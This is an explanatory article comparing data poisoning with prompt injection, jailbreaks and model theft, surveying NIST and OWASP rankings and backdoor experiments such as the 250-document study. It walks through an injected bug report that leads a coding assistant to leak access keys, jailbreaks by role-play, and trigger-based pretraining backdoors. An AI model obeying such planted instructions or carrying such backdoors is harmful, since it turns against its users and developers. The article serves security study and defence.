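# Data poisoning compared with prompt injection, jailbreaks and model theft as threats to AI systems

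## How AI systems are built and attacked

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training data so that a model a developer later trains on it behaves, in some respect, as the attacker wants. Security researchers usually discuss it alongside three other attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or message that a deployed model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Model theft means copying a model, either by taking its files or by reconstructing it from its outputs.

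### The life of a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights. The possible attacks depend largely on who can supply text to the model, and when. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) divide a model's life into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and treat each stage as a security boundary.

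The process starts with a web crawl, in which automated programs fetch public pages. Many developers build on Common Crawl, a public archive of pages collected this way. Anyone who can publish online can add material at this stage by running a blog, commenting on a forum or uploading code. Someone can also buy a web domain listed in a published dataset and replace its content, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes.

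The developer then runs the crawled pages through a curation pipeline, a sequence of programs that extracts the text, filters out junk and removes duplicates. The people who maintain the filters have access at this stage, as do the publishers of any ready-made dataset the developer adds. Outsiders normally don't, but they can write pages that look good enough to pass the filters.

The next step is pretraining, the first and largest training stage, which gradually adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the curated text better. Only staff and suppliers with access to the training machines can interfere directly. But earlier interference is hard to spot because there is too much text for any team of people to read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens for efficient training.

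A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent. The developer fine-tunes it on sample answers, trains it towards answers that raters prefer, and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The datasets are much smaller than those used in pretraining and people check them more closely, but many people contribute to them, including hired writers, raters and sometimes ordinary users whose feedback is used in training. Other companies may then fine-tune the model again for their own purposes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further opportunity for attack after fine-tuning, because developers routinely share merged weights and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) openly, and an attacker can tamper with one before others download it. A rater and a person who uploads an adapter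 have very different access, and *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) criticises existing life-cycle schemes for hiding such differences under broad headings.

Once a model is deployed, its weights stay fixed until the next update, and it starts to take in text from strangers. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes each conversation, and users write their questions. Many systems add retrieval, which fetches documents when a user asks a question and places them in the model's input. Anyone who wrote a web page, PDF, email, support ticket or code repository in the searched collection can therefore get text into that input. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, also reads the results of its actions, which may include text written by someone else. Some systems keep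 a memory of notes that carry over between sessions, so a sentence saved there can affect the model weeks later.

All of this reaches the model as a single stream of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of deployed systems to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare this problem to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into a field meant for data.

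According to *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that probe computer networks for weaknesses, corrupting a model's pretraining text affects every system later built on that model, while manipulating what a deployed model reads is the more practical attack and the one most widely observed.

### Threat models and security goals

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and access. Without one, readers can learn very little from the claim that an attack works. For example, an attack that requires a copy of the weights is a serious threat to a model that anyone can download, but an unlikely one to a model whose weights are kept on a company's servers.

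Attackers fall roughly into three groups according to how much they know about the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the standard definitions in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, a black-box attacker can only send it queries, and a gray-box attacker has something in between, such as the architecture without the weights. White-box tests are useful for finding the worst case, though few real attackers know so much. Similarly, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. An attacker who posts pages to the open web usually won't know it.

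Vassilev and colleagues list four kinds of attacker access that matter for generative models. An attacker may be able to control part of the training data, query the model, control a resource that the model reads while running, or change the weights.

Attackers are traditionally said to want to breach one of three security goals. Integrity means that the system does what it should. Availability means that people can use it when they need it, and an attacker can break it by making the model useless or very slow. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, including users' data, the training data and the weights. Jailbreaks don't fit these goals well, because a jailbroken model is available, leaks nothing and does what the person typing asks, while the victim is someone else. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth category, misuse enablement, for attacks that get round the restrictions a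 system's owner has placed on it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add five goals to the traditional three, including "agency control", which means keeping a model within what its user intended and its tools permit.

### One coding assistant, four attacks

A company might train its own language model and sell a coding assistant built on it. The assistant reads a customer's project, looks up documentation, runs commands and proposes changes to the code.

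Suppose first that an attacker uses data poisoning to create security holes in other people's software. Months before an AI company's next web crawl, they upload a batch of ordinary-looking programs in which one particular library always appears with an unsafe setting. The crawler collects the programs, they survive curation, and the model learns to associate the library with that setting. The attacker has touched only public web pages and may never find out whether the attack worked. The harm appears perhaps a year later, when a customer's programmer uses that library and accepts code suggested by the company's coding assistant. This harms the customer and the people who rely on the customer's software, and may also harm users of any other model whose developer crawled the same pages.

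The planted behaviour in this case is a backdoor, which appears only when a trigger is present. A trigger can be a word, a string or a situation, and here it is the use of the library. In their chapter on predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. That requirement is too strict for the coding assistant, whose users will supply the trigger themselves as they work. Fendley and colleagues allow for an attacker who chooses as the trigger a condition that already occurs in normal inputs and then waits. Poisoning doesn't always need a trigger, since a saboteur might only want to make the assistant worse for everyone.

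Prompt injection doesn't require the attacker to act before the model is trained. For example, a stranger files a bug report on a customer's public project and hides in it an instruction meant for any AI system that processes the report. When a programmer asks the assistant to work through the open bugs, the model treats the hidden text as part of its instructions and sends the project's access keys to the stranger. The attack takes one document and, within minutes, harms the customer, who is the assistant's legitimate user. Because the model's weights haven't changed, deleting the report stops the attack from happening again, although the stranger still has the keys. By contrast, deleting poisoned web pages doesn't fix a model that has already learned from them.

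In a jailbreak, the attacker is a customer who manipulates the model using only their own messages. For example, someone with a paid account might want working malware, which the model normally refuses to write, and reword the request or present it as role-play until the model complies. The model produces the forbidden output immediately, but the malware harms its victims later, and they may never have heard of the assistant. The company is more likely to suffer legal trouble and a damaged reputation.

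Finally, a competitor may want the model itself. They can break into the company's servers and copy the weights, which gives them the whole model, or open an account and send a very large number of queries. They can then use the answers to reconstruct all or part of the model, which is called model extraction, or to train a model of their own, which is called distillation. Distillation becomes theft when done without permission. Customers notice nothing. The company suffers, perhaps when a suspiciously similar product goes on sale, and it may struggle to prove anything. Other people can suffer later because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, extraction is often a step towards further attacks. Anyone who knows a model's weights and architecture can prepare white-box attacks against it.

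### Where the NIST taxonomy places each attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev and colleagues, is the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The latest final edition is from March 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The coding assistant's four problems fit into this taxonomy as follows.

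| Attack | Stage | Access needed | Main goals in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Integrity, availability; with a backdoor, also privacy |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Control of a resource the model reads | Integrity, availability, privacy |
| Jailbreak | Deployment | Queries | Misuse enablement |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Queries | Privacy |

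"Privacy" in this scheme covers the confidentiality of the model as well as that of personal data, so it includes extraction. The taxonomy has a separate chapter for predictive systems such as image classifiers. The typical attack on these systems once deployed is evasion, which means altering an input so that the classifier makes an error, such as misclassifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

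In its chapter on generative AI, NIST classifies data poisoning as a supply-chain attack, alongside model poisoning, in which the attacker supplies a model that has already been tampered with. Fendley and colleagues stress the same distinction, because the literature uses "poisoning" for both and a model poisoner, who runs the training, has far more power than someone who can only plant data. The word is also used for planting documents in a retrieval collection, which NIST classifies as indirect prompt injection because no training takes place.

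The line between prompt injection and jailbreaking is less clear. NIST calls an injection "direct" when the user types it and "indirect" when a third party plants it, and it defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user to get around restrictions on the model's output. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or one of its goals. Most attacks can be classified by who wrote the text. An attack is a jailbreak if the user wrote the text to defeat the developer's rules, and an indirect injection if an outsider wrote it to turn the system against its user.

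The table omits the theft of a model's weights from a server because NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the computers that host a model to ordinary cybersecurity. Yet copying the weights gives an attacker more than querying the model is likely to.

NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, gives them their own index, and replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

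### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker intended. If testers plant 300 bug reports containing malicious instructions and the coding assistant follows the instructions in three of them, the rate is 1%.

A defence that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 1% success rate, the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to under 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%.

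Real attempts are seldom independent. An operator may ban an account after a few suspicious requests, and a trick that fails once may fail every time. Attackers also learn from their failures and change what they send, which the formula does not account for. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find. Automation makes this concern more pressing. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, argues that defenders should now plan for attackers who can fail repeatedly and keep trying. The title refers to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which investigators reconstructed around 17,600 actions that AI agents took over four and a half days.

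Repeated attempts help an attacker most with jailbreaks and prompt injection, where trying again takes almost no effort. A poisoner has to wait for the next training run. The published success rate of a backdoor also covers only how often the trigger works once the poison is in the model, and leaves out the chance that curation removed the planted pages before training. Fendley and colleagues pair this rate with a measure of how well the model still performs on inputs without the trigger, because a backdoor that makes the model visibly worse is more likely to be investigated. A 90% success rate for a backdoor and a 1% rate for an injection therefore don't show that poisoning is the greater danger.

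## How the ranking of threats has changed since 2004

### Spam filters and the first poisoning attacks

Spam filters were among the first learning systems to face determined opponents, and much of the early research on attacks concerns them. In simplified form, a learned filter gives every word a score according to how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the scores:

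score = Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate mail) ]

If a message's word scores add up to more than a threshold, the filter sends it to the junk folder. Spammers can evade the filter by replacing high-scoring words or adding words with negative scores. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied evasion rather than poisoning in *Adversarial Classification*. They modelled it as a game in which each change carries a penalty for the spammer, and designed a filter that anticipates the changes with the lowest penalties.

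*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) distinguished attacks on the training process from attacks on a finished system. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how an attacker could poison SpamBayes, a free spam filter. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. After training on these emails as spam, the filter gives those words higher spam scores and starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder, until the user gives up on the filter. In a more targeted version, the attacker sends emails containing words likely to appear in one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, so that the filter hides it from the recipient.

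An attacker can poison a mail filter that retrains on incoming mail, because the attacker wrote some of that mail. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) makes the more general point that poisoning can target any classifier that keeps learning from data collected while it is in use.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) turned poisoning into an optimisation problem. A support vector machine sorts items into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and the training examples nearest the boundary determine where it runs. The attacker adds a wrongly labelled example, calculates how moving it slightly would change the classifier's error on a separate set of data, moves it in the direction that raises the error fastest, and repeats. According to *Poisoning Attacks and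 Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single example placed this way raised the error rate on images of handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The result describes a worst case, because the attacker had to know the learning algorithm and all of its training data, which is much more than someone sending mail to a stranger's spam filter knows.

### Adversarial images and Tay

Researchers then turned to images. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. This was evasion again, but against systems far more impressive than spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traced the field from early work on simpler algorithms to deep learning, and argued that the two lines of research had more in common than they appeared to.

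The best-known public failure of those years was closer to poisoning. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users bombarded it with racist and abusive messages, it started posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" in its catalogue of attacks on AI. It is an imperfect example of poisoning, because users could also tell Tay to repeat a sentence, which involves no learning. But the case was easy to understand, and company managers remembered it.

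### What companies feared in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on their machine-learning systems. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, health care, government and cybersecurity. The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most.

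Ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. Model inversion, which means reconstructing training data from a model's outputs, got four votes, as did backdoored models. Three chose membership inference, or working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Only two chose adversarial examples, and nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as altered road signs. (The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

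So the attack that had dominated recent research came near the bottom. Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no cars or drones to attack. They think poisoning came first "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". One financial technology company that used machine learning to recommend products said it worried about inappropriate recommendations and mentioned Tay by name.

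These votes show what people worried about, but only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst called the topic "futuristic" compared with the fraudulent emails and malware they dealt with. The sample contained no start-ups, and most of the organisations had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. Each organisation could choose only one attack, so an attack that all of them ranked second would have received no votes. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), an interview study inspired by this one, cites a similar finding by Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 participants and concluded that practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they gave priority to making the product work.

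### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. Its lists have no legal force, but Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline.

The list for language models began in the spring of 2023, when Steve Wilson, then at the security company Contrast Security, was using ChatGPT to summarise research on the subject. As he recounts in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he gave ChatGPT some examples from the web list and asked it to draft a similar one for language models. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the original web list, without telling him that ChatGPT had produced most of it. Williams encouraged him to continue.

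Hundreds of volunteers then reworked the list. In OWASP's draft of July 2023, training data poisoning was third and model theft was absent. A leftover link in the same draft labels poisoning as number ten, so it had apparently risen seven places in the few weeks between drafts. According to OWASP (2023), contributors to the finished version proposed 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting, with model theft ranked last.

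OWASP has since published two more editions and a separate list for agents. These are the places of three of the main attacks:

| OWASP list | Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Model theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model applications, 2023 | 1st | 3rd | 10th |
| Language-model applications, 2025 | 1st | 4th | Within "unbounded consumption", 10th |
| Agentic applications, 2026 | Within "agent goal hijack", 1st | No entry of its own | No entry of its own |
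| Language-model applications, 2026 | 1st | 5th | Within "unbounded consumption", 6th |

Jailbreaks have no row because OWASP has never given them a separate entry. The 2023 list treats "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, so it's impossible to tell how much of prompt injection's top ranking is due to users bypassing a model's rules and how much to outsiders attacking its users.

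In the 2025 edition, published in November 2024, OWASP renamed "training data poisoning" as "data and model poisoning". *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampered models from public repositories as well as planted data. OWASP dropped the entry on insecure plug-in design and split its subject between the entries on excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs) and the supply chain. "Overreliance" became "misinformation", and two new entries covered leaked system prompts and weaknesses in retrieval databases.

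Model theft became part of "unbounded consumption", which began in 2023 as an entry on overloading a model with costly requests. The reasoning is that someone who can send unlimited queries can run up a large bill, slow the service down or collect enough answers to copy the model. However, the 2023 entry on model theft also covered breaking into a server and copying the weights, which doesn't fit easily under excessive use.

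OWASP published the agentic list, dated 2026, in December 2025. Its sixth entry, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, is "memory and context poisoning", which means planting text that an agent stores or retrieves while it runs. NIST would call this indirect prompt injection. Other entries include tool misuse, privilege abuse and failures that spread from one agent to another.

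OWASP's newest edition for language-model applications, dated 3 August 2026, keeps the ten categories but reorders eight of them. OWASP renamed system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure" to cover everything an application places in a model's input without showing it to the user. It also expanded the poisoning entry again, which now includes both tampering with data that a system retrieves and fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour.

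Poisoning has therefore slipped one place in each edition while its definition has expanded. These small drops depend on how the entries around it moved, and don't necessarily mean that anyone judged poisoning to be less dangerous. In 2025 sensitive information disclosure and supply chain risks overtook it, while output handling, previously second, fell behind it. In 2026 the only change above it was excessive agency's rise from sixth to third, which pushed supply chain and poisoning down one place each.

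OWASP wrote the 2023 edition of its list for people who design and build applications on top of language models. Most of them rent a model from another company and can't inspect its training data, but they can control the permissions they give it. A list for companies that train models might well rank poisoning and theft higher.

### Votes and incidents

Until 2026 the ranks came from expert judgement alone, though Wilson had wanted more data. In an interview about the second edition, reposted by Malware News, he explained that standard records of software flaws were a poor fit for language models. A database either is or isn't open to SQL injection, but every language model accepts untrusted text and is vulnerable to some degree. His team instead surveyed practitioners and received more than 100 responses. Many of the newcomers, he said, came from AI security start-ups. These companies have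 a commercial interest in the risks they help to rank, although their judgement may still be sound.

It is less clear whether the agentic list ranks risks by incident data. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as built from real incidents. OWASP (2025) says that hundreds of experts shaped the list and designed its entries to respond to known cases, such as hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. This suggests that the experts considered incidents when choosing the risks, but not that they ranked the risks by the number of incidents.

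OWASP added incident counts to its ranking method for the 2026 language-model list. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them to assign a category. The practitioners' vote still makes up three quarters of the final ranking, and the incident data makes up one quarter. The project's leaders said they didn't want one year of noisy data to override the vote, but wanted the data to count enough to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote.

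The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. It ended up seventh. The two agreed on sensitive information disclosure. Prompt injection was the voters' clear first choice, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone.

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to strong defenses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project calls this a "defense effect". This is plausible, since a well-guarded bank may have few robberies and still need its guards. But the count may also be low because victims don't notice or report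 injections. Whoever classifies the incident may also file it under its consequences, so that an injected instruction that makes an agent leak a customer's records counts as information disclosure or excessive agency. The count alone can't show which of these explanations is right, or whether voters overestimate the risk.

Wilson's own remarks to ReversingLabs don't fit well with the defence effect. He said attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, model-level defences can't explain the low count, and the explanation would have to be the permissions and checks around the model.

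The same allowance could be made for poisoning, since a backdoor that works as intended may go unnoticed and therefore be missing from a public database. Voters who rank poisoning fifth are partly guessing about attacks that nobody would have recorded. The ranks are best read as the opinion of informed practitioners, adjusted slightly using a year of incomplete evidence.

### Why the ranking changed

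The ranking has changed mainly because of changes in who can reach a model and how. Spam filters learned from strangers' emails and Microsoft's chatbot Tay from strangers' tweets, so an attacker could corrupt the training data by sending messages. With most language models, a poisoner has to wait for the next training run. Meanwhile, public chat interfaces let anyone send text to a powerful model directly, and plug-ins and browsing let anyone with a web page do so indirectly. OWASP's 2023 examples of prompt injection already included instructions hidden in a web page and in a job applicant's CV.

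This accounts for prompt injection entering the list in first place. Prompt injection could not rise any further, but the rise of excessive agency from eighth place in 2023 to sixth and then third fits the same explanation. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that when the list began, most applications were chat windows or tools that performed a single step. By 2026, agents with memory, file access and a range of permissions had become normal. The rise of excessive agency is also the best-supported change in any of the lists. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition, says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

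The growing value of the targets also helps explain the change in rankings. Pete Pickerill of the software company Liquibase points out that a manipulated agent can take harmful action, whereas a manipulated chatbot can embarrass its owner. But the tools that make an agent a more valuable target also give attackers new ways in, so the rankings can't be used to separate the effect of value from the effect of access.

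The value of a model doesn't by itself explain how highly model theft ranks. Leading models have become much more expensive to build and worth far more to a thief, yet theft fell from second place in the 2020 interviews to tenth in 2023 and then lost its separate entry. A likely reason is that the people answering had changed. Sixteen of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed built models with standard software toolkits, and two more built theirs from scratch. One large retailer worried that a rival would reverse engineer its proprietary algorithm. A company that rents a language model has no model of its own that could be stolen in this way. The rise of unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth doesn't show renewed concern about theft, because OWASP attributes it to the cost of dealing with excessive use.

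Attacks have become easier in some respects. Optimising a poisoned example in 2012 took mathematics and a full copy of the training data, while a basic prompt injection takes a few ordinary sentences, and scans of the web have since found such instructions on public pages. Unbounded consumption has also risen because reasoning models and connected tools let an attacker trigger a lot of expensive computation with one cheap request.

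Researchers found in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, which made poisoning look much easier than many people had assumed. Yet poisoning fell from fourth to fifth in the next edition. Voters may have given little weight to a laboratory result, or they may have been more impressed by what agents were doing in their own companies.

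The idea that better defences push attackers towards other methods has the least support. Testing it would require evidence that attackers switched methods after defenders blocked one, which a ranking of risks doesn't provide. Improper output handling, or passing a model's output to other software without checking it, may be an example. It fell from second to fifth to tenth, and developers have had conventional remedies for it for years. But Advait Patel, a security engineer who created an OWASP tool called DockSec, says it dropped because the entries above it had become more urgent, not because the risk had shrunk.

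Displacement is more plausible within a single type of attack. Spammers changed their wording when filters learned the old words, and Pickerill says that prompt injectors can now hide instructions in images and audio as well as in documents. An attacker who switches from text to images to get around a defence may succeed, but OWASP still counts the attack as prompt injection.

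## How poisoned training data changes a model, and how much is needed

### An optimisation problem with two levels

A data poisoner chooses some of the training documents, and the developer's training run turns all of them into weights. The attacker's optimisation problem therefore has the developer's inside it. Let C be the clean data, P the poisoned documents and θ a possible setting of the model's weights. The developer's training looks for

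θ*(P) = argmin over θ of Σ loss(θ, d), summed over every document d in C and P

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a document, and "argmin" means the setting that makes the sum smallest. The attacker then has to

choose P, with at most n documents, to maximise success(θ*(P)) while keeping change(θ*(P)) small

"Success" is the probability that the model does what the attacker wants, averaged over prompts that contain the trigger. "Change" is how much the poisoned model differs from one trained on C alone, on prompts without the trigger. The amount of poison an attack needs is the smallest n that raises success to a chosen level.

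In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who can change only the labels of training examples and wants a classifier to misjudge one chosen item. They proved that measuring how well a dataset withstands this attack is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. No known algorithm can solve every large case of an NP-complete problem exactly in a reasonable time, so they calculated upper and lower limits on robustness instead.

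Testing a single choice of P on a language model takes a whole training run, so researchers write documents that look promising, train a model on them and measure the result, rather than searching for the best P. A successful attack shows that n documents of that design are enough, but if the attack fails, a better design might still succeed with n documents.

During training, a model processes documents in batches, and after each batch the training program shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Suppose a poisoned document contains a rare trigger followed by random characters. The model at first gives those characters very low probabilities, so the loss is high and the document strongly influences the update. Memorising the characters doesn't help, because they differ from one poisoned document to the next, but the model can learn that almost any token may follow the trigger. Clean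 documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so they provide no direct evidence against this pattern. This could explain why extra clean data might fail to dilute a backdoor, but clean training keeps changing the same weights, so the backdoor may still weaken.

### Degradation and false beliefs

Poisoning can degrade a model's general performance, teach it a falsehood or plant a backdoor. Unlike a backdoor, a falsehood affects every user who asks about the subject. The amount of poisoned data needed may depend on different factors in each case.

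Researchers often measure general degradation by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A good model has low perplexity on ordinary text.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the training text was corrupt, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, K × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and K and a are fitted to the results. The exponent a wasn't a whole number and drifted with model size and training time.

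This is odd, because the simplest theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2. A fully trained model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss. A little poison moves it a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved that a fractional exponent requires something less smooth. One candidate they found is heavy-tailed data, where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of these examples during training reduces the poison's effect but also loses information. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is, and this produces a fractional exponent.

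Halder and colleagues worked out the exponent relating damage to the share of poison for a simple form of linear regression in which the chance of a value above t falls as t^(−q). The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the amount of data, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful compared with the number of dimensions. For q = 4, these are 2/3 and 3/2. Cutting the poison to a thousandth of its original share would then reduce the damage about 100-fold in the first case and about 32,000-fold in the second, compared with a millionfold under the simple theory. Small doses may therefore do more general harm than the simple theory predicts. Halder and colleagues present the link from this regression to real language models as a hypothesis. They also used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do and planted no backdoors, so we can't tell from their law whether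 a backdoor depends on the share of poison or the number of poisoned documents.

The best-known experiment on training models to hold false beliefs concerns medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) on 31.4 billion tokens, and models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, according to the supplementary material. They had a commercial chatbot write fake medical articles, which made up 0.5% or 1% of the smaller models' training text.

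In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they also report a test with far less poisoned data, in which they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost five US dollars to generate. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. A developer who relied on those tests would therefore have missed the poisoning.

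The increase is modest, but it required no trigger. The researchers measured it by having the models complete unfinished sentences on medical subjects, which is not how patients use a finished assistant. Clean training data contains a large amount of accurate text about vaccines that counteracts false claims about them, but nothing that counteracts a made-up trigger. The amount of poisoned text needed to instill a false belief therefore probably depends on how much the clean data contains about the subject, so obscure drugs would require less than common ones. The study doesn't test this directly.

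### The assumption of a fixed percentage

Until 2025, researchers generally described a pretraining poisoner's budget as a percentage of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set the budget at 0.1%, which they argued was realistic because an attacker could reach it by editing Wikipedia alone. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then post-trained the models in the ordinary way, first on sample answers and then on preferences between answers, to see which effects of the poisoning would survive.

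The study tested one false-belief attack and three backdoors. For the false beliefs, the researchers planted conversations that favoured one product over another or got a factual comparison wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer. The finished models consistently favoured the planted answers. The first backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and it worked on up to 100% of prompts. The second made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose an operator's private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this backdoor leaked more text than a handcrafted attack extracted from clean models.

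The third backdoor was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it failed. Safety training left the poisoned models about as safe as the clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern, since they were trained on only about 5% of the data used for the original models.

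Zhang and colleagues also reduced the share of poisoned training data in tenfold steps for the gibberish attack. The attack clearly survived post-training at 0.001% of the data (one million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens).

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, large models are harder to poison than small ones, because developers train them on more text. At 0.1%, the attacker must plant a billion tokens for every trillion in the training set. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test whether the percentage or the absolute number of poisoned tokens matters, because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens.

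### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They assumed an attacker who can insert a fixed number of documents and wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They first used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, to vary the quantity of clean data without changing the model's size. This gave eight combinations of model size and dataset size, with 6 billion to 260 billion training tokens. For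 each combination they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack, which trains a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They chose it partly because they could measure its effect during pretraining. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. To test each model, they had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish has high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from those before it. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50.

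The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one, but this made no noticeable difference. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in each run, after the model had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

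A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the total dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

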